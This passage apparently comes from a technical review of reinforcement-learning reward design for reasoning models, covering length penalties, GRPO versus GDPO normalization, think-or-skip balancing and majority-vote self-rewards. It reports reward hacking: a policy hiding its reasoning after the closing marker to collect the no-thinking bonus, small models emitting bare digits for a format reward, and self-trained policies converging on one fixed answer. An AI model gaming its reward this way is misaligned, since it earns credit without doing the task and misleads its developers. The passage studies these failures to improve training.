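Lee and colleagues describe the first run with β at 0 as stable. It met their criterion for stability, but at the last checkpoint its accuracy on MATH-500 was 4.2 points below its peak. It did much worse on harder tests.

| Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% / 5,553 | 76.4% / 7,958 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 55.3% / 9,579 |
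| Correctness only | 88.8% / 4,091 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% / 2,255 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 33.2% / 4,767 |
| GRPO+LP | 68.0% / 561 | 40.2% / 965 | 0.0% / 1,810 | 32.5% / 1,222 |
| ACOER | 88.4% / 2,134 | 78.1% / 3,509 | 36.7% / 8,922 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0% to 10.0% means six fewer solved. On OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems, the stable run lost 22 points and finished level with GRPO+LP, which had collapsed. The stable run's responses were still almost four times as long as GRPO+LP's, so average length showed little of the decline. A team that monitored only MATH-500 would also have missed most of it.

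### A bonus that adapts during training

ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) is the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose. Wrong answers receive no length term, and a correct answer of length ℓ earns

1 + αₜ · log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/Bₜ)) / log 6

where the budget Bₜ is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. If correct answers average 2,000 tokens, the budget is 1,700. An answer of 1,700 tokens earns no bonus, and one of 850 tokens earns 0.70 αₜ. Because of the logarithm, each further cut below the budget earns less than the one before.

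The weight αₜ starts at 0.02 and, after a warm-up of 200 steps, changes with accuracy. It grows by 2% per update unless the moving average of accuracy has fallen by two points or more over 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5%. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5, and with steady accuracy it would take 163 updates to reach the maximum. A weight that rises until accuracy falls and then shrinks might also make performance oscillate.

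After 1,200 steps, ACOER had cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. It used about as many tokens there as the first run with β at 0 but kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench. However, accuracy on level 5, the hardest in MATH-500, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues caution that the small gains elsewhere are not statistically significant.

The reasons for this success are less clear. In groups where every answer is correct, αₜ cancels like any other weight, so lowering it when accuracy falls reduces the pressure to shorten responses only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. It also isn't obvious that the moving budget slows the shortening. With a fixed limit, the reward gained by cutting a response by 10% falls as responses shrink, whereas a budget that shrinks with them keeps that gain constant until the budget reaches its minimum. The formula as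 printed is also undefined for correct answers more than about 2% longer than average, so the software must handle those in a way that Lee and colleagues do not describe.

The paper reports no separate results for the three parts of the method. The evidence for stability comes from one small model and apparently a single ACOER run. Since one of the two runs with β at 0 also avoided collapse, one stable run is little evidence of how often ACOER would collapse.

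### Other rewards that shorten only correct answers

Singh and colleagues, whose early experiment failed, also restricted the length reward to correct answers. An answer 30% shorter than the recent median for problems of similar difficulty already earns at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so shortening it further adds little reward. They combined this with a program that deletes unimportant reasoning steps from some rollouts.

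Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 39.8% to 48.2%, while its average response length fell from 7,600 tokens to 4,800. Part of the gain probably came from more responses finishing within the token limit. Singh and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 tokens, and the original model averaged 9,200 on AIME, so many of its responses must have been cut off.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the target length at the median length of the correct responses in each group. A correct response 50% longer than the target gets a total penalty of 0.5. The method divides this penalty among steps of about 350 tokens, giving a smaller share to steps that make the model more confident in the right answer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average length over five benchmarks from 9,775 tokens to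 3,486 and raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Without the length penalty, the other parts of the method raised accuracy to 52.5%.

When Li and colleagues instead applied the same fixed penalty to every step, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.7%, close to the original model's 83.4%. On AIME 2024 it was 25.2%, compared with 33.9% for the adaptive penalty. Raising the overall weight of the step rewards also hurt the AIME results most. Strong pressure for brevity hurt accuracy most on the hardest problems, as it did in the stable run by Lee and colleagues.

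None of these runs collapsed, but they lasted only 623 steps. Accuracy in the second run with β at 0 fell from 87.8% at step 400 to 80.6% at step 600. The pressure to shorten responses also has no natural end when the target is the group's own median, because some correct responses will exceed it however short they become, unless they are all the same length.

### Audio reasoning that vanished or exploded

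Reasoning can also disappear without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. They used GRPO for 400 steps with eight responses per question and compared three rewards.

The plain reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. Response length held steady briefly and then fell almost to zero. A richer reward added up to 0.5 for meeting written criteria, such as citing a particular sound as evidence, with another model as judge. Responses then grew without limit, since a longer response can meet more criteria. The full reward also included a length term,

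0.15 × (1 − ℓ/256)

and with it length stayed within a narrow band.

| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Correctness and format | Fell almost to zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With criteria, no length term | Exploded | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With criteria and length term | Stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

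The policy that had almost stopped reasoning was more accurate than the original model on all three audio-understanding benchmarks, so this isn't length collapse in the sense of reasoning becoming too short to solve the problem. Many of the questions evidently need little written reasoning. But the policy trained with the full reward scored about three points higher, which suggests that some reasoning was still useful.

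The stable run also contradicts the claim that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers always leads to collapse, because its length penalty applied to every response. The rubric criteria could offset this penalty. If a criterion carries a fifth of the rubric's weight, meeting it adds 0.1 to the reward, as much as the penalty subtracts for 171 tokens. Rewards within a group of wrong answers could therefore differ because of reasoning quality as well as length. To keep those differences, Yu and colleagues removed any criterion that all the responses in a group met or all failed, and had the judge propose new ones.

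Accuracy on MMAU stayed between 77.2% and 78.0% with the coefficient of the length term anywhere between 0.05 and 0.20, so the balance did not require a precise weight. However, the runs were much shorter than those of Lee and colleagues, and the model reasoned less to begin with.

### Shrinkage caused by the loss function

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains how reasoning could shrink even without a reward for brevity. When most answers are correct, GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response should favor short responses, because of the length bias described earlier. This might have contributed to the vanishing reasoning in the audio run, although Yu and colleagues did not test it.

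Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with each, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO removes far more tokens from the update than GRPO does, and it removes more from wrong answers than from correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update and push the model toward shorter responses.

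The training data also affected response length. With GSPO, responses shrank when the training set contained only ViRL39K, a collection of questions about images and diagrams, but grew when Liu and colleagues added the harder mathematics problems from *DAPO*.

The remedy multiplies each response's contribution to the loss by its length, which cancels the averaging. On AIME 2024, it improved on GSPO by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter text model and 6.9 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. For the vision-language model, it gained 1.6 points over GRPO on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, but only 0.5 points over GSPO. GSPO therefore scored about a point higher than GRPO on that test, although its responses shrank while GRPO's grew.

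## Summed rewards in which the easiest one dominates

Besides correctness and length, developers may reward a valid format, code that runs without errors, or answering without long reasoning. They usually add the rewards together and apply GRPO to the total. Training then tends to raise whichever reward the policy can obtain soonest, while the harder one, often correctness, stalls or falls.

The most detailed study of this problem is NVIDIA's GDPO paper, by Liu and colleagues. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

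### What the total hides

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a problem, and each response gets two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The table shows the advantage of the better response before the batch step. The other response has the negative of that advantage.

| Rewards of the two responses | Totals | GRPO on the total | Each reward normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
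| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Separate normalization gives a response that earns both rewards twice the credit of one that earns a single reward, whereas GRPO gives them the same credit. (Liu and colleagues get 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they divide by G − 1 in the standard deviation.)

The last row shows a limit of the method. With two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, responses that all have the same total always get advantages of zero. Liu and colleagues claim otherwise for three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but each response's second score is 1 minus its first, so the normalized values cancel. Equal totals can produce non-zero advantages only with unequal weights or more than two rewards.

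In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that, with the competing responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage for a caption depends only on its total reward. A caption that scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for coverage therefore gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. They regard this as lost information, though a developer who adds the two rewards with equal weight has chosen to treat these captions as equally good.

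GDPO still adds up weighted rewards. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation sets new weights in every group, and the reward that varies least gets the largest weight. This can help a reward that the others would outweigh, but it can also give too much weight to one that hardly matters.

### A format that the policy never learned

Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also distinguishes the second row of the table from the first. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, in which a model learns to send correct requests to outside software. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the reference. They averaged the results over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

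| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the correctness reward rose about as much as under GDPO, but the policy never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation may be the scale of the rewards. When only format varies in a group, ordinary GRPO scales up the difference to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, format can change an advantage by at most 1 point, while correctness can change it by up to 6.

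Format was slower to learn than correctness here, although it is usually the easier reward. *SAW* (2026) reports the same order for GRPO in this training setup, with correctness levelling off early while format kept changing. How easy a reward is depends on the task and on what the policy can already do.

### Short answers first, correct answers later

The mathematics runs are a clearer case of an easy reward interfering with a harder one. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The software cut responses off at 8,000 tokens.

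The length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dropped during those steps and then recovered, faster and further under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline again under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO. Training ended 100 steps later, too soon to tell whether GRPO's decline was permanent.

Under GRPO, the longest response in each batch grew sharply after step 400, even though the average length reward stayed almost perfect. Under GDPO, the longest responses kept getting shorter.

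The next table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens. During testing, responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

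Liu and colleagues emphasize that the smallest model (1.5B) scored 6.3 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. However, GDPO did not make that model more accurate than it was before training. It made responses much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Both larger models became less accurate on AIME under either method.

The 1.5B model did improve on easier tests. Its accuracy on AMC, another competition, rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. For the larger models, the two methods scored nearly the same on tests other than AIME, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some of them.

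### Why smaller weights changed so little

If the policy optimizes length too heavily, the obvious correction is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7B model and kept the weight on correctness at 1. The middle columns of the next table show accuracy and the share of overlong responses on AIME. The last two columns are for a different length reward, explained below.

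| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the weight barely affected how often the policy exceeded the length limit. The share of overlong responses clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and it stayed below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, the policy optimizes the easy one almost regardless of its weight.

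Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the policy can solve a problem with probability q if it stays within the limit, and with a higher probability p if it doesn't. With a length weight of w, the short attempt earns q + w on average and the long one earns p. Long reasoning therefore pays only if

p − q > w

At a weight of 1 this can't happen. At 0.5, the second 4,000 tokens would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which is likely for few problems. At 0.25, a gain of more than 25 points is enough, so some long solutions earn a higher expected reward than short ones.

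GRPO's normalization further weakens the effect of the length reward's weight, because the weight cancels in groups where only length varies. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before applying the weights, so they still have an effect in such groups. But GDPO's results were just as insensitive to changes in the weight above 0.25, which suggests that cancellation was not the main reason for the insensitivity.

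### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on a correct answer. This is the same idea as restricting a continuous length bonus to correct answers, but with a single length limit instead of a sliding scale.

Now the short attempt earns q(1 + w) on average, and long reasoning pays if

p > q(1 + w)

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time within the limit and 40% of the time beyond it. Under the original reward, a long attempt scores higher on average than a short one only if the weight is below 0.3. Under the conditional reward, the long attempt scores higher at every weight tested, because a short wrong answer gets no reward. On an easy problem that the policy solves 90% of the time either way, a short attempt scores higher under both rewards.

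The results fit this. With a weight of 1, the conditional reward raised the share of overlong AIME responses to 29.2% under GRPO and 12.3% under GDPO. On the much easier MATH problems, the share stayed at 2.7% under GRPO and 1.4% under GDPO. Correctness dipped only slightly in early training, and lowering the weight now had a visible effect. Accuracy on AIME reached 57.7% under GDPO, above the untrained model's 55.4%.

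Changing the reward mattered at least as much as changing the normalization. With GRPO, a conditional reward weighted at 0.25 raised the average over five tests from 68.3% to 70.6%. Switching to GDPO with the same reward added 0.6 points. With a weight of 1, GRPO's average stayed at 68.3%, and Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into better accuracy holds only for that weight.

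An invented group of 16 responses shows how the two changes interact. Seven responses are correct and within the limit, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong but within the limit. Both weights are 1, and the numbers are advantages before GDPO's batch step, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
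| Short and correct | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Long and correct | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Short and wrong | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

With the original length reward, GRPO treats the long correct solution exactly like a wrong answer. GDPO penalizes it almost four times as heavily as a wrong answer, because the length reward hardly varied when only one response in the group broke the limit. This would explain GDPO's tighter control of length, but it makes its higher accuracy harder to explain. With the conditional reward, both methods rank the long correct solution above the wrong answers.

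### Always thinking or never thinking

A policy that chooses between two ways of answering can settle on the one with the higher average reward and stop using the other. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted a reasoning model to think at length about hard problems and answer easy ones directly. They found that placing an ellipsis at the start of the reasoning section made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B sometimes close that section immediately and go straight to the solution. Before training, its choice did not depend on the problem's difficulty.

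Their initial reward was:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | +1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | +2 | −1 |

A response with thinking earns, on average, the policy's accuracy with thinking. A response without thinking earns 2 times its accuracy minus 1 times its error rate, which comes to 3 times its accuracy minus 1. Skipping therefore pays when

3 × (accuracy without thinking) − 1 > (accuracy with thinking)

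If thinking solves a problem 80% of the time, skipping it earns a higher average reward once the direct answer is right more than 60% of the time. Tu and colleagues measured the untrained model's accuracy with prompts that forced it to think or to skip thinking, which allows a rough version of the same comparison for whole tests.

| Test | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Average reward with thinking | Average reward without |
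|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.1% | 70.4% | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 15.8% | 0.28 | −0.53 |
| Average of five tests | 48.6% | 37.5% | 0.49 | 0.13 |

As intended, the reward favors skipping the thinking on MATH and thinking on AIME. But a policy that has not yet learned to tell easy problems from hard ones can only make one choice for all of them, and thinking earns more reward on average. The training problems were a different mixture, and an 8,000-token limit would have cut off some of the long responses, so the calculation shows only which choice the reward probably favored during training.

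During training, the policy rapidly collapsed into always thinking. Once it rarely skipped thinking, few groups contained an example that could teach it when skipping was better.

Tu and colleagues also added a small length term for correct answers. A correct response one standard deviation shorter than the average correct response gained about 0.05, and one that was one standard deviation longer lost about as much. The policy then collapsed in the other direction and never produced any thinking. Although the term is small compared with rewards of 1 and 2, it alone determines the advantages in groups whose responses are all correct and all include thinking.

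### Keeping both choices in use

Their solution, batch-level balancing, reduces the reward of whichever choice is too common. If thinking makes up a share z of the batch, and z is above one half, the software calculates

δ = 2(z − 0.5)

A correct response with thinking then earns 1 − δ instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −δ instead of 0, so the average reward for thinking falls by δ. When skipping is too common, a similar rule lowers the rewards for skipping.

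When 90% of the responses in a batch use thinking, δ is 0.8. At the average accuracies in the table, thinking would then earn −0.31 and skipping it 0.13, so training would now favor skipping. The two would earn the same if about 68% of responses used thinking. Because the balancing subtracts the same amount from every response with thinking, skipping is still more favorable on easy problems than on hard ones, and the policy can learn to treat the two differently.

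When every response in a group includes thinking, subtracting δ from all their rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Balancing therefore works only through groups that contain both choices, and it could not bring back a choice that had vanished completely. It can still work when one choice is rare. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a stronger model, included thinking in almost every response at first, but under balancing the share of responses without thinking grew sharply between steps 100 and 200.

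Tu and colleagues used balancing only in the first of three stages. The second stage returned to the original reward with a longer token limit, and the third added a length term. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for the 1.5B model.

| Stage | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, normal prompt | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| Before training, prompt with ellipsis | 44.2% | 7,453 |
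| After balancing | 45.6% | 6,465 |
| After the original reward | 51.4% | 7,295 |
| After the length term | 51.7% | 5,108 |

The original reward caused a collapse when training started with it, but not when it followed the balancing stage. By then the policy had presumably begun to choose whether to think based on the problem, so neither choice was better on every problem. When Tu and colleagues skipped the second stage, accuracy ended at 47.6%. After full training, 90.1% of the policy's MATH responses without thinking were correct, compared with 56.4% of those with thinking, as one would expect if it used thinking mainly for the harder problems.

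The trained policy still reasoned in the responses labeled as having no thinking, however. When Tu and colleagues forced it to close its reasoning section immediately, it scored 50.9% and used an average of 4,722 tokens overall and 8,668 on AIME. Under a similar prompt, the untrained model had scored 37.5% and used 2,528 tokens. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can move its reasoning after the closing marker, which is a form of reward hacking. The higher reward for skipping thinking depended on where the reasoning appeared, so a policy could earn it while still reasoning. The token savings are still real, because the totals count the whole response.

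### Small models that learn the format and lose the mathematics

Very small models rarely earn the harder reward, which the policies in the cases so far could earn fairly often. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about half a billion to one billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem and at most 200 tokens per response. The reward was the sum of a correctness term and two easier terms, one for giving an integer, since every GSM8K answer is an integer, and one for placing the reasoning and answer between the right markers.

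| Model | Accuracy before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Falcon3-1B-Instruct | 32.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.3% | 36.2% |

The figures after training are averages over three runs. Part of Falcon3-1B's drop in accuracy may come from the test, which counted an answer as wrong if the software could not extract it. But the model's correctness reward also stayed flat during training, while it immediately improved on the format terms.

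Qwen2.5-0.5B failed differently in a run that Le and colleagues examined. Its responses became much shorter, the integer reward rose sharply, and the reward for the markers did not change. The policy had learned to write almost nothing but digits. Length collapsed even though brevity was not rewarded, because a bare number was the easiest way to earn the integer reward. Runs varied widely around the average of 27.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

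Llama3.2-1B improved by almost ten points under the same kind of reward. Le and colleagues had given it a worked example in each prompt because without one it never earned the correctness reward. A policy that sometimes answers correctly can learn from that reward as well as from the format reward.

Memory-R+ addresses this by adding two rewards based on past responses. It stores correct and wrong responses separately. A new response earns one reward for resembling correct responses to similar problems and another for differing from the stored wrong ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards can then differ because of reasoning as well as format. Final accuracy rose to 33.7%, 34.0% and 40.5% for the three models, and none of the runs collapsed.

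The improvement may not require memory. Falcon3-1B reached 35.3% when the cosine length reward of Yeo and colleagues replaced the memory terms, slightly more than with Memory-R+. However, Le and colleagues describe a cosine run on this model in which no reward improved, so the plotted run seems to be atypical. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, some runs with the cosine reward produced responses of the maximum length.

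Some models are too weak to learn even the required format. In *COPO* (2025), a well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.1 and a correct one earned 1. The base versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B still averaged a reward below 0.1 after 300 steps, while the instruction-tuned 0.5B model produced the format reliably within 40 steps.

A format reward can be useful early in training if the model is already capable. Xin and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for format alone matched the progress from a correctness reward for about the first 15 steps. After that, the model had nothing more to learn from the format reward, and its accuracy levelled off.

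### When separate normalization can do harm

Normalizing each reward separately keeps a reward with a small scale from having too little influence on the sum. But it treats a reward that varies little the same way whether its scale is small, the policy has mastered it, or the remaining variation is noise.

If a share p of the group earns a reward of 0 or 1, earning it raises the separately normalized advantage by

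1 / √(p(1 − p))

The gap in normalized advantage between responses that earn the reward and those that don't is 2 when half the responses earn it, and 4.1 when either 1 or 15 of 16 do. A rare correct answer therefore gets a large positive advantage, which is desirable. A rare lapse in a format that the policy already follows almost every time gets an equally large negative advantage, although there is little left to gain.

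That emphasis is desirable for some goals. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, describes it as a strength that a reward for avoiding safety violations keeps its influence even though it varies little. Developers who care mainly about correctness may want a formatting reward to lose influence when it varies little.

Separate normalization can also amplify noise, which is a greater danger. If half the answers in a group are correct and a style judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, adding the style score to a correctness reward of 0 or 1 makes almost no difference. After separate normalization, the style score counts as much as correctness. A correct response one standard deviation below the average style score then gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong response one standard deviation above it gets −1 + 1 = 0, so the policy would learn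 nothing from the difference between them.

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that the small constant in the denominator steadies a reward that barely varies. This is true if the variation is small compared with the constant. In the style example, the constant would have to be close to 0.01 or larger to help. It does not help when one response in 16 breaks a format rule, because the standard deviation is then 0.24. The paper's runs did not have this problem, and in them GDPO gave about 2% higher accuracy on average than GRPO.

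The batch step can add to the magnification, although *GDPO* reports that training sometimes failed to converge without it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, the step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose rewards vary. If only a quarter of the groups still vary, their advantages double. The paper proposes adjusting each reward's weight according to how far the policy has already saturated it. Adding the correction for correlated rewards from *CorrGRPO* (2026) to GDPO would not solve this problem, because it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor and so doesn't change the balance between rewards.

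Direct tests of harm are scarce. Verma reports four failed variants of separate normalization. The plain version, with five rewards, failed, which Verma attributes to dilution of the correctness signal. If the five rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, rescaling their sum in the batch step does shrink the correctness signal to 1/√5, or 45%, of the size it would have alone. A second version was unstable, a third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and a fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None of them beat a single combined reward that rewarded secondary goals only when the answer was correct. This is weak evidence, because the variants differed in several ways at once and a memory failure is not evidence about normalization, but it supports the same remedy as the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues.

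Another hint comes from their programming experiment, in which they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems, first with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, and then with a third reward for code that ran without errors. The third reward was easy to get because it did not depend on correctness, so a program that ran without errors received it even if its output was wrong.

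| Test | GRPO, two rewards | GRPO, three | GDPO, two rewards | GDPO, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 45.1% |

The figures are the average share of test cases passed. Adding the easy reward lowered GDPO's result on all four benchmarks, by as much as 3.3 points, while GRPO's rose on three. GDPO still produced fewer programs with errors and fewer overlong responses than GRPO, so it did better on the added goals, though apparently by passing fewer test cases. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

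Other results favor separate normalization, including those on captions. In a comparison on self-generated rewards in *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization and drifted down without it. The gains are most plausible when the rewards differ in scale and each still carries useful information. When a secondary reward is easy to earn with a wrong answer, giving it only for correct answers addresses the cause directly, provided that the policy finds correct answers often enough to learn from them. A model like Falcon3-1B might not, and a separate format reward may be the only signal available to it at the start.

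## Majority-vote rewards that end in one answer for every problem

A checker needs reference answers, which are expensive to produce, and there may be nobody who can supply them for problems at the edge of human expertise. So researchers have tried to train models on rewards computed from the models' own outputs.

The most common reward of this kind is a majority vote. The policy answers a problem several times, the software treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and every response with that answer earns 1. If eight responses end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7, the four that end in 12 earn 1 and the others earn 0, whatever the true answer is. Confidence rewards instead favor responses whose tokens had a high probability under the policy.

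Both rewards are based on the observation that a model's most consistent answers are right more often than its other answers. This is true of many models before training, but training on these rewards can make it false.

### Random text and a fixed answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of how such training ends. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 responses per problem and measured its accuracy on three competitions outside the training data. Accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. On the MATH training problems and on 919 older AIME problems, training with majority votes did about as well as training with reference answers.

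On the 17,398 harder problems from *DAPO*, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked around step 400 to 600 and then fell sharply, while the run with reference answers kept improving. Training for more than two passes through MATH led to a similar collapse.

When performance fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL distance from the original model both jumped. The responses became essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. Measuring average entropy would not have revealed this answer collapse, because the text before the answer was more random than before.

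Shafayat and colleagues explain that a policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets the maximum reward because its sampled answers always agree. A policy that gives each problem its own fixed answer, such as 12 for one and 7 for another, also gets the maximum. The reward alone therefore doesn't favor a shared answer, so the cause must lie partly in how training reaches the maximum. Once the policy is there, all the advantages are zero and nothing moves it away.

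### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of the vote on a single problem as sharpening, meaning that the policy becomes increasingly certain of the answer it already preferred.

Their theorem starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the vote in place of the checker. One fully optimized round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the KL coefficient. With β at 1, an answer that begins with 40% of the probability would rise to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% in successive rounds. (This requires measuring the penalty from the latest policy in each round. With a fixed reference model the answer would stay at 64%, but at a typical β of 0.001 either version takes it practically to 100%.)

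He and colleagues assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. They conclude that the policy ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is correct. The responses that lead to the answer keep their original proportions, so the endpoint resembles Dymetman's filtered model, except that the filter keeps the majority answer instead of the correct one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result. The theorem's convergence rate applies to fully optimized rounds. Real training takes one gradient step per round and converges more slowly.

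Sharpening can explain the early gains. It raises accuracy to 100% on a problem that the policy solves 60% of the time, but lowers it to zero on one where the right answer has 30% of the probability and a wrong answer has 40%. Over a whole training set, accuracy would end at that of the original model's majority votes, which is usually higher than that of single responses. The theorem does not explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem, because most of the majority answers would have to change, and the first assumption rules this out.

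He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, to observe sharpening without interference between problems. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's most likely response was correct. That response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training on one problem also affected others. When the model was trained separately on each of six problems whose highest-reward response was mostly wrong, it still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Sharpening had corrected the same two problems before, so the experiment shows that sharpening spreads between problems, but not that it usually helps.

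### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues then trained the same model on the *DAPO* problems with five different rewards.

| Reward | Score of a response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the commonest, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average KL distance between a uniform distribution and the policy's next-token distribution | Slow decline |
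| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens | Length collapse |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens | Repetition collapse |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy at each position | Repetition collapse |

The last three outcomes follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred, so a very short response receives a much higher reward.

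Averaging removes that incentive but rewards the policy for adding predictable text. A hundred tokens of reasoning with a probability of 0.8 each have an average log-probability of −0.22. If the policy adds 900 tokens of a loop in which each token has a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.03, and the response earns a higher reward for the same reasoning.

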